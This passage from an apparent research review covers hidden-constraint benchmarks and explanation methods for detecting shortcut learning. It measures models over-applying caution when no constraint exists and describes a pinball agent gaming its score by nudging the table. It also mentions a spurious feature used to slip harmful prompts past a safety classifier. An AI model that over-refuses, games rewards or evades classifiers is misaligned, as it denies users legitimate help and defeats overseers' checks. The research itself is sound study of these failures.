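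The similarity between the curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. Over 14 evenly spaced points, a straight decline and a single sudden drop at the midpoint have a correlation of 0.87. A model that accounts for the constraint could also produce a slope, since a longer distance is a second reason to drive. Stronger evidence is that six of the seven models still prefer walking at 100 metres.

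The models also had to answer immediately, without writing anything first. Under this condition, GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six phrasings of the car-wash question, but in Wunderlich's test, where it generated its answer as text, it chose "drive" in one of ten runs. The curves may therefore poorly predict what a model recommends in conversation.

The models did better on tests involving price and weight. When Li and colleagues varied how cheap an unsuitable shop was, five of six models chose the suitable shop at every price. When the question was how to get a heavy purchase home, four of six chose correctly at every distance. The curves again had similar shapes, but the shift was large enough to produce the right answer.

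### Five kinds of hidden constraint

Li and colleagues next measured how widely such failures occur with the 500-prompt Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). A hidden constraint applies in 142 prompts, and another 141 are versions rewritten so that it no longer does. The rest vary the strength of the cue, state the constraint more openly, or contain no conflict. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and Qwen3-32B graded the answers.

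On the prompts where the constraint applies, accuracy averaged 84.2%, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. Most of the errors were on what Li and colleagues call presence constraints, where an object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of these right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.0%, and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. In 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, weakening the cue raised average accuracy from 70.0% with the strongest version ("literally 50 meters") to 84.3% with the weakest ("about 2 miles").

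Accuracy on the rewritten prompts was lower, at 73.9%. That could mean that models pick the cautious option out of habit, but HOB cannot establish this because the rewrites differed from the originals by ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs counted as minimal. The marking was also less reliable for the rewrites. Two human annotators agreed with the judge on 75% and 87% of the rewritten items they checked, compared with 89–97% elsewhere.

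### Minimal pairs and the selectivity score

CORE-100 is the third and best controlled of the tests by Li and colleagues. It contains 100 scenarios, each with a second version in which a small edit removes the constraint, such as changing the couch to a lamp. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. Volunteers trained by the researchers read 141 candidate scenarios. Five volunteers rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario. A scenario was kept only if at least four of the five agreed on the right action in each version. In July 2026, ten models chose between two labelled options, seven times per version. A short program read the choices, so no language model had to judge them.

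Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model picks the cautious option (hiring the van) when the constraint is active, and $p_R$ the probability that it picks the same option when the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference between them, and the balanced score puts it on the scale of an accuracy:

$$S=p_A-p_R,\qquad \text{balanced score}=\frac{1+S}{2}.$$

A model that always recommends hiring a van has $p_A=p_R=1$, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced score is 0.5, the same as guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 has $p_A=1.00$ and $p_R=0.18$, so its selectivity is $1.00-0.18=0.82$ and its balanced score is $(1+0.82)/2=0.91$.

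Ordinary accuracy on constraint questions is just $p_A$, and a little algebra shows how far it departs from the balanced score:

$$p_A-\frac{1+S}{2}=\frac{p_R-(1-p_A)}{2}.$$

Here $p_R$ is the rate of over-activation, or applying a constraint that isn't there, and $1-p_A$ is the rate of missing a constraint that is there. Ordinary accuracy overstates a model's performance whenever over-activation is more common than missed constraints. For Claude Opus 4.6, the excess is $(0.18-0)/2=0.09$.

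| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
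| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Over-activation, or choosing the cautious option in both versions of a scenario, was the more common error in all ten models, so ordinary accuracy ($p_A$) overstated how well each one did. It also ranked the models differently from selectivity. Claude Opus 4.6 came first by $p_A$ but fourth by selectivity, because it chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 scenarios, though it never missed a constraint in its usual answer. Llama 4 Scout chose the cautious option in both versions of 39 scenarios and missed the constraint in another 19.

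Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, but the raters' score of 0.867 lies inside the 95% intervals for three of the nine, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison also favors the raters, because the same ratings determined which scenarios were kept. Requiring four of five raters to agree on each version guaranteed them a selectivity of at least 0.6. New raters would probably score somewhat lower.

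Selectivity weights both errors equally, but an adviser might not. Hiring a van to move a lamp wastes some money, whereas trying to carry a couch on foot fails altogether. A cautious model may therefore be giving reasonable advice.

The two errors occur in different places. The table shows the average accuracy on HOB and the pooled results from CORE-100 as percentages.

| Constraint | Example | HOB accuracy | CORE-100, right when active | CORE-100, over-activation |
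|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | the car must be at the car wash | 61.5 | 72.9 | 18.8 |
| Capability | nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0 | 92.3 | 20.6 |
| Validity | a car with a flat tyre cannot drive | 93.3 | 99.5 | 21.5 |
| Scope | a petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9 | 99.6 | 21.4 |
| Procedure | the shop has closed | 81.7 | 99.7 | 28.0 |

The constraints that models miss are mostly presence constraints, whereas over-activation varies little with the type of constraint. When asked about getting new tyres from a shop across the street, models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem is too sweeping for their own data. On the 16 presence scenarios, GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5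 were each right 96% of the time.

### Requests that nobody could carry out

SaliTrap, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues that includes the slotted spoon, tests a related failure. It consists of 1,145 impossible requests, with an average of six distracting numbers per request. One asks how many trips a worker needs to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, carrying at most 8 kilograms per trip. Another asks how much change a supermarket will give for 28 amusement-park tokens. To pass, a model must point out the obstacle and decline to produce the plan.

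Wu and colleagues included only items that a solver model had failed. Experts wrote a few examples, and a language model expanded them into many more. Other models checked that each new item was still impossible and sounded natural. A solver then tried to answer it. If the solver noticed the obstacle, a language model rewrote the item to hide the obstacle better.

Scores on SaliTrap therefore do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model always fails 100 of 1,000 draft items and never fails the other 900. If only the items it fails are kept, its failure rate rises from 10% to 100%. The selection also affects the models unequally, because only four of the 12 that Wu and colleagues later tested had taken turns as the solver: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

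Claude Opus 4.7 still had the highest avoidance rate, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 (45.5%), Claude Opus 4.6 (44.5%) and GPT-5.4 (41.2%). The other eight models scored below 30%, with MiniMax-M2.7 the lowest at 8.8%.

In many failures, the model does notice the obstacle. GLM-5.1 recognised it early and did the calculation anyway in 44.0% of its answers. This scoring might penalise a reply that the funnel will leak but that a sealed container would need 38 trips, although many users would welcome such a reply. Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 answered 31.1% of the items without any objection, but their other figures for the model add up only if this share includes answers that raised the objection late.

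Avoidance was lower on items that contained more numbers, which Wu and colleagues take as support for the idea that numbers distract the models. But this compares different items, which may also differ in other ways, so deleting numbers from the same item would be a better test.

Wu and colleagues' evidence that the models have the knowledge is the follow-up described earlier, in which they asked about the obstacle without the distracting task. The four models they questioned answered correctly in 90–97% of cases (96.5% for GLM-5.1, 94.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 91.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 90.1% for Kimi-K2). However, they built that question from a one-sentence statement of the impossibility, so it nearly named the obstacle. The result shows that a model can agree that an open funnel won't hold sand, which is easier than noticing the problem unprompted.

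### Whether a better prompt fixes the problem

Wu and colleagues conclude that instructions alone close much of the gap. The best instruction tells the model to check first whether the tools and conditions allow the task, and to stop if they don't. It raised avoidance from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two other instructions raised it by 18 to 22 points.

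Li and colleagues found that prompting did little to improve selectivity on CORE-100. They gave four models three instructions: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, and break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, a gain of 0.041 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions raised its over-activation by 0.049 and its accuracy on active constraints by only 0.004.

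SaliTrap has no control items. Every request in it is impossible, so an instruction that made a model reject everything would score 100%. A control item could be a feasible version of the same request, such as one with a bucket in place of the funnel. If the best instruction raised GLM-5.1's rejections from 26% to 57% on the impossible requests and from 0% to 30% on the feasible ones, the gap between the two rates would grow by only one point. Nobody has measured how often the model rejects the feasible versions.

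Li and colleagues also tried a fourth instruction, which told models to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on active constraints barely changed, but its over-activation rose by 0.31 and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

Paired scoring does not fully explain the disagreement. On CORE-100, accuracy on active constraints also hardly rose, with a largest gain of 0.033, so ordinary scoring would have shown little improvement too. The clearest case is GPT-5.4, which missed the constraint in about 8% of its answers, nearly all of them in presence scenarios. Listing the conditions corrected almost none of these misses.

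The same instruction had mixed results on HOB. It raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten runs from 51.2% to 57.8%. But that share fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on prompts where a constraint applies, so the whole gain came from the other prompts. For GPT-5.4, the share rose by 10.6 points where the constraint applies and by 12.1 points where it doesn't. A general drift towards caution would not produce both gains. Li and colleagues decline to explain why the results on CORE-100 differ, since the two tests use different pairs, answer formats and marking.

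The tests' different requirements probably matter too. SaliTrap's instructions tell the model not to continue with an impossible task, and continuing after noticing the problem was one of the main ways to fail. An instruction can change that behaviour without making the model better at noticing problems. In CORE-100, the model chooses between two actions, so it has no task to refuse. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of the ten models on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4% of SaliTrap's traps, the third-lowest rate of the 12.

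Published fixes for the car-wash question itself have the same gap in their evidence. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0% to 100% with layered instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with one such layer alone, but at most 30% when that layer was part of a longer prompt.

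### Ambiguity, reasoning modes and newer models

Many people who saw the car-wash question blamed its wording. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, suspected that he had not made clear where the car was. If so, a model could assume the car was already at the car wash, which would make walking the right answer.

CORE-100's raters read the same text as the models, and a scenario stayed only if nearly all the raters agreed. The presence scenarios met that standard, so they were clear enough for people. Li and colleagues also compared versions that state the missing fact with versions that add an irrelevant remark of the same length. Stating the fact raised accuracy by 0.11 for Qwen3-32B, 0.12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.16 for Llama 4 Scout, while the irrelevant remark made almost no difference. These models can evidently use the fact when it is stated. Missing it otherwise still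 counts as a failure, because the scenarios test whether models can infer unstated facts.

Another common reply is that reasoning modes solve the problem. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the failing models are typically small or have thinking switched off. The Hacker News commenter's trial partly supports this. With medium reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's answer was to drive, though it had failed all ten of Wunderlich's runs under default settings. GPT-5.2's answer was still to walk, even with high reasoning.

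Larger tests also show that reasoning before answering only partly fixes these failures. Kimi K2 Thinking was right in two of Wunderlich's ten runs. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before every answer, got 57.8% of HOB's presence prompts right, and 85% of those in CORE-100. On BrainBench, thinking modes added about three points to the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues did not vary the amount of reasoning in their paired test, so longer reasoning might still improve selectivity where a prompt to think step by step did not.

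Marina Danilevsky, another scientist whom IBM quotes, says that the original question no longer works as a test because it has been on Reddit and models have learned it. That may be too confident, since a later vote among models, Opper's undated *AI Roundtable Poll*, still went 36 to 13 in favour of walking. But success on the original wording now proves little, and a new scenario with a matched control is more informative.

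There is little evidence on the newest models. Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive in another of Opper's polls and explained that the car has to be there, but that was a single answer to a well-known question. CORE-100 is the most careful of these tests, but it covers only models released before its data collection in July 2026. Later models would have to be tested on its pairs to find out whether they still choose to hire a van for the lamp.

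## Explanation methods: which inputs decided the answer

Explanation methods can suggest which cue to test, and editing the input can then confirm that the model uses it. The most common kind of explanation method produces an attribution map for a single answer. If the map for a picture of a horse is brightest in an empty corner, the corner is worth editing, even if nobody had suspected it.

### Passing the score back through the network

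Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a model's output score among the parts of its input. It starts from the score for one answer, such as "cow", and works backwards one layer at a time. At each neuron (a unit that adds up weighted inputs), it splits the neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what each contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the basic rule as

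$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j,\qquad z_{ij}=x_i w_{ij}.$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $x_i$ is the signal from neuron $i$ in the layer below, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. Neuron $i$ may feed several neurons, so its relevance is the sum of what comes back from each. The fractions for each neuron $j$ add up to 1, which keeps the total constant from layer to layer. The relevances of the pixels therefore add up to the original score:

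$$\sum_p R_p=f(x).$$

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an electrical circuit, where all the current that flows into a junction also flows out.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 4 and three inputs, which respond to grass, horns and sand. The table shows how the 4 is split among them under the basic rule and two variants that Lapuschkin and colleagues also used. The first variant counts only positive contributions. The second doubles those positive shares and divides −4 among the inputs with negative contributions.

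| Input | Signal × weight | Contribution | Basic rule | Positive only | Doubled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 3 × 2 | 6 | 3 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| Horns | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Sand | 1 × (−1) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three rules keep the total at 4 and rank grass first, but they assign sand a relevance of −0.5, 0 or −4. A heatmap therefore depends on the rule as well as the model.

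Many other methods use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. For this neuron, the gradient is the three weights (2, 3 and −1), so horns rank first even though grass contributed twice as much to the score.

An input can have high relevance even when removing it would not change the answer. Some networks contain pooling units that pass on only the largest of several signals, and Lapuschkin and colleagues assign all the relevance to the largest. If two patches of grass give signals of 5.0 and 4.9, the first gets all the relevance, but deleting it lowers the unit's output by only 0.1. A heatmap can suggest where to edit an input, but researchers have to make the edit to find out whether the cue matters.

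### The tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher-vector model, an older design that summarises small patches of an image as a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to them. The other was a deep network already trained on ImageNet. They were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision (a ranking score out of 100) of 80.5 for the Fisher-vector model and 81.6 for the deep network.

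In the heatmaps, the deep network's relevance fell mainly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's fell mostly on the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets had such a tag, so relying on it raised a model's benchmark score. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited pictures to confirm that the Fisher-vector model relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, its answer changed to "horse". Removing the tag left the deep network's answer practically unchanged. These examples are few, but across the test set the Fisher-vector model also recognised a considerably larger share of tagged horses than untagged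 ones.

The same model recognised boats by the water in the lower part of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues partly blame its design, which computes separate features for different regions of the image, making a cue in a fixed position easy to learn. They also note that the deep network had learned from many more kinds of animal in ImageNet.

### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

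Checking heatmaps one by one takes too long for a large collection, and a person can easily miss a pattern that recurs in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort the maps into groups first. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in a class, such as all the test pictures of horses.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
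3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to the few maps most like it.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph, and look for a sudden jump between them.
5. Divide the maps into as many clusters as there are eigenvalues before the jump.
6. Have a person look at each cluster and judge whether the model is using a legitimate feature.

The fourth step uses the graph Laplacian, $L=D-W$, where $W$ is a matrix with a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for every connected group of maps with no links to the rest.

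If four maps are linked in two separate pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.10 to 2 still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of this matrix, which allows comparisons between collections of different sizes.

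The eigenvalues for the Fisher-vector model's horse heatmaps jumped after the third and fourth. Of the four clusters, one showed horses with riders, another showed hurdles and other riding-competition equipment, and two showed the tag. The tag probably formed two clusters because its position differed between portrait and landscape pictures. Clustering the photographs themselves, or the deep network's heatmaps, produced only one dense group. The separate clusters therefore came from how the Fisher-vector model used the pictures, which is hard to detect from the pictures alone.

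Maps also look alike when the animals stand in similar positions, so a cluster alone is not evidence of a shortcut. In later comparisons, SpRAy also had difficulty with rare groups and complex features.

### Blue borders and ignored flippers

SpRAy also uncovered a cue that the deep network was using. For one cluster of aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps were brightest along the top and bottom borders. Manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes had not revealed this.

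The cue came from the preprocessing code. The network accepted only square images, so the code filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this produced smooth blue bands. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried other fillings and found that random noise lowered the aeroplane score most and sky blue least. In pictures without an aeroplane, strips of sky blue raised the aeroplane score, more at the top and bottom than at the sides.

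Most of the relevance still lay on the aeroplanes themselves, so the network did not depend mainly on the borders. These tests measured average changes in the score, not how many answers the borders changed. The horse tag is the more serious failure, but it occurred in a model that was not a deep network.

In a third case, a deep network learned to play a pinball video game by trial and error and scored above human level. The heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers, and recorded games showed the network steering the ball by nudging the table. It sent the ball through one switch four times to earn an extra ball, then bounced it through another switch repeatedly for points. The game's tilt penalty allowed this nudging, but a real machine would soon have ended the turn.

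The reward was the game score, and the designers had assumed that a high score would require ordinary play. No misleading label was involved. The heatmaps and the recordings agree, but a more direct test would be to blank out the flippers and check whether the agent still plays the same way.

Heatmaps can also reveal a sensible strategy. In Breakout, where the player knocks out a wall of bricks with a ball, relevance shifted during training from the ball to the paddle and then to the edges of the wall. The agents were learning to dig a tunnel there, as good human players do. Gradient maps of the same agents never highlighted the tunnel.

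### Clever Hans effects in models trained without labels

Many current systems train a small, task-specific classifier on a representation, which is the set of numbers an image encoder produces. The encoder is often unsupervised, meaning it learned without task labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined whether several such encoders relied on unintended cues.

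They needed a method that did not depend on a particular classifier, so they explained why an encoder treats two pictures as similar. A common similarity score multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two representations and adds up the products. If two X-rays have the representations (3, 1) and (2, 2), the score is $3\times2+1\times2=8$, and the first product accounts for three quarters of it. Their method, BiLRP, uses LRP to trace each product back to pairs of regions, one in each picture.

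The first case was PubMedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on it had an accuracy of 88.6%, with both classes weighted equally. It correctly classified every test image from a large collection without COVID-19 cases, but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images from a smaller, more varied collection, which also supplied all the positive cases. BiLRP showed that the similarity between positive X-rays came largely from text printed on them.

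The 40% comes from 10 false alarms in only 25 pictures. The heatmaps do not prove that the text caused those errors, because the varied collection drew on many sources that may differ in other ways.

Kauffmann and colleagues had stronger evidence about general-purpose encoders. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web, relied partly on a logo to match pictures of garbage trucks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered versions of the same picture, used the truck. On pictures of fish, all three responded mainly to the people holding the fish. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers built on each encoder, compared with a network trained on labelled pictures.

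| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo test is clearer than the fish test because it only adds a logo to the same pictures. The fish test selects different pictures, which may be harder for other reasons. The network trained with labels lost 2.0 points on them, so CLIP's loss of 2.7 points means little. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, much more than the network trained with labels.

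Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects more to the training methods than to the data. Text inside a picture helps CLIP match the picture with its caption, and a person in the centre remains visible after the random cropping that SimCLR and Barlow Twins use. The explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other two models, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

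Their last case was a simple fault detector for factory products, which flags a picture if it differs too much from pictures of products without defects. LRP showed that it relied partly on fine pixel noise across the whole image. When a better resizing program improved the images by smoothing this noise away, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

A flaw in an encoder can affect many systems because every classifier built on it uses its output. If the encoder responds strongly to people and barely to fish, a fish classifier has little besides the people to learn from, however good its labels are. Teams may miss the flaw if each tests only its own task on data with the same cue, and fixing one classifier doesn't fix the others. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore recommend repairing the encoder. But what counts as a flaw depends on the task, since sensitivity to text is useful for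 reading road signs.

### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but not which of their properties matters. A bright patch on a horse could mean that the network relied on the horse's shape, colour or texture. Other methods look for such properties in the network's internal state.

A concept activation vector represents one property chosen by the researcher. In the method Anders and colleagues describe, the researcher collects pictures with the property, such as stripes, and pictures without it, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets using the network's internal states at one layer. The classifier's weights define the vector's direction in that layer. TCAV, the standard test, measures how often moving the internal state slightly in that direction would raise the score for a class.

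Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested TCAV on networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays. They had planted a cue in the training images of one age group. TCAV detected the network's reliance on the cue when it was a hospital tag or a stripe pattern, but struggled when it was a blurred background. When they tested medical concepts but not the planted cue, the results for a flawed network and a normal one were too similar to tell apart. A concept test can therefore check only for cues that the researcher already suspects.

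A sparse autoencoder can look for features without a list of concepts. It is a second network that learns to describe the first one's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) uses one to study false alarms on construction sites, where a model may report danger because a worker and an excavator appear together, whatever the distance between them. For an internal state $h$, the autoencoder computes

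$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and constants $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. In this study, $k$ was 32 and the dictionary had four times as many features as $h$ had numbers. Researchers can then check which features are active when the model gives a false alarm.

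*AudioSAE* (2026) reports that Bricken and colleagues used such features to build a classifier for harmful prompts. They found that one feature carried a spurious correlation, which they could exploit to get harmful prompts past the classifier. But *AudioSAE* also cites work that found such features had no advantage over simple linear classifiers for several tasks.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that among thousands of features, many will appear by chance to correlate with anything a researcher looks for. If 10,000 useless features each have a 1% chance of passing a test, about 100 will pass. The construction study partly guards against this by selecting features on one part of the data and evaluating them on another.

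A model's internal state may also contain a feature that does not affect the answer, as seemed to happen with the hidden constraint in the car-wash question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a related method that describes internal states in words. The paper likens accurate reconstruction of those states to the horse's correct answers, since neither reveals how the answer came about.

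Changing the feature and measuring the output gives better evidence. Kauffmann and colleagues disabled the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on the original pictures barely changed (from 85.0% to 85.2%), but accuracy on trucks with added logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, so the text features had evidently caused the loss of accuracy on pictures with logos.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also aims to remove the need for a human inspector. Its method maps connections between concepts inside an ImageNet classifier and flags concepts that the model relies on but that rarely occur with the object in an unbiased setting. Someone must still decide which setting counts as unbiased.

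### Sanity checks on saliency maps

Some methods would produce a convincing heatmap that highlights the horse for almost any network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed two tests for this ("saliency map" is another name for an attribution map). One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, so it cannot learn what the classes look like. If the map stays the same, it can hardly explain what the original network learned.

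Several popular methods failed these tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, did not depend on the network's weights or training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods fully passed both. For a handwritten zero, most methods gave similar-looking maps whether the network had learned from correct or random labels.

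The choice of pictures may explain some of these failures. If a picture shows only a zero on a blank background, a map can highlight nothing but the zero, whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation may be more informative than the first tests suggested, but a map of a single object on a plain background is still weak evidence of what the network has learned.

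Anders and colleagues cite work showing that someone who wants to deceive can alter a model so that its heatmaps look almost any way they like, without changing its predictions. So an engineer who receives a learned component from a supplier cannot rely on heatmaps alone.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The experiment by Adebayo and colleagues also tested heatmaps. They planted a cue (a tag, stripes or a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. To confirm that the cue controlled the flawed networks' answers, they added it to pictures from other classes. This had to change the answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for a normal network.

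When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged pictures, the heatmaps usually highlighted the tag, but they also did so for normal networks that did not use it. The table shows how similar each map was to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, and the integrated gradients method adds them up along a path from a blank picture to the real one.

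| Method | Bones, tag used | Bones, tag not used | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the network did not use the tag than when it did. Someone who saw such a map would probably reject a sound network. *Feature salience* (2026), which reports experiments on watermarks and image lightness, likewise argues that explanations reflect how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

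Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some participants knew about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
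| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who knew about the cue and saw its TCAV score rejected the flawed model. Heatmaps lowered its rating from 4 to 3, even among people who had not been warned about the cue. But 3 is a neutral rating, which might not stop a team from releasing the model.

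Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks on pictures of simple shapes with a planted cue and 100 on pictures without it. They then trained a classifier to identify which kind of network had produced an explanation, and tested it on networks it had not encountered. Using heatmaps, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even when the picture came from the cue's class but did not contain the cue.

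They also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a simple test case, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, so a high score does not guarantee an informative map.

However, their own classifier had an advantage that an engineer lacks, because it learned from 70 networks with the same cue it later had to detect. The result shows that the cue leaves traces in the maps, but not that anyone could recognise the traces of a cue they had never considered.

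The aeroplane borders answer the criticism better, because SpRAy found them when nobody suspected them. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither LRP nor SpRAy. In their version of the unknown-cue problem, the engineer also sees only pictures without the cue, whereas an audit of the original data would include pictures with it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that such audits have repeatedly found hidden failures, and mentions a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital markers in X-rays. These successes do not show how many other shortcuts the audits missed.

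Anders and colleagues combined the methods so that each makes up for a weakness in another. They extended SpRAy to collections as large as ImageNet and used it to find suspicious clusters of pictures. They then built concept vectors for the suspected artefacts and tested whether the network was sensitive to them. Nobody has to guess the cue before the concept test, but a person still has to decide whether hurdles, for example, are an artefact or a reasonable clue that the picture shows a horse.

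## Evidence from hospitals, hiring and face recognition

Heatmap audits usually examine data that a model's developers already hold. External validation tests the model on data from a site, machine or population that supplied none of its training data. Researchers compare this external score with an internal score from an i.i.d. test, which uses new examples from the original source. External validation is an o.o.d. test, but no experimenter controls what changes, and several things usually change at once.

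Most of the medical studies below report AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

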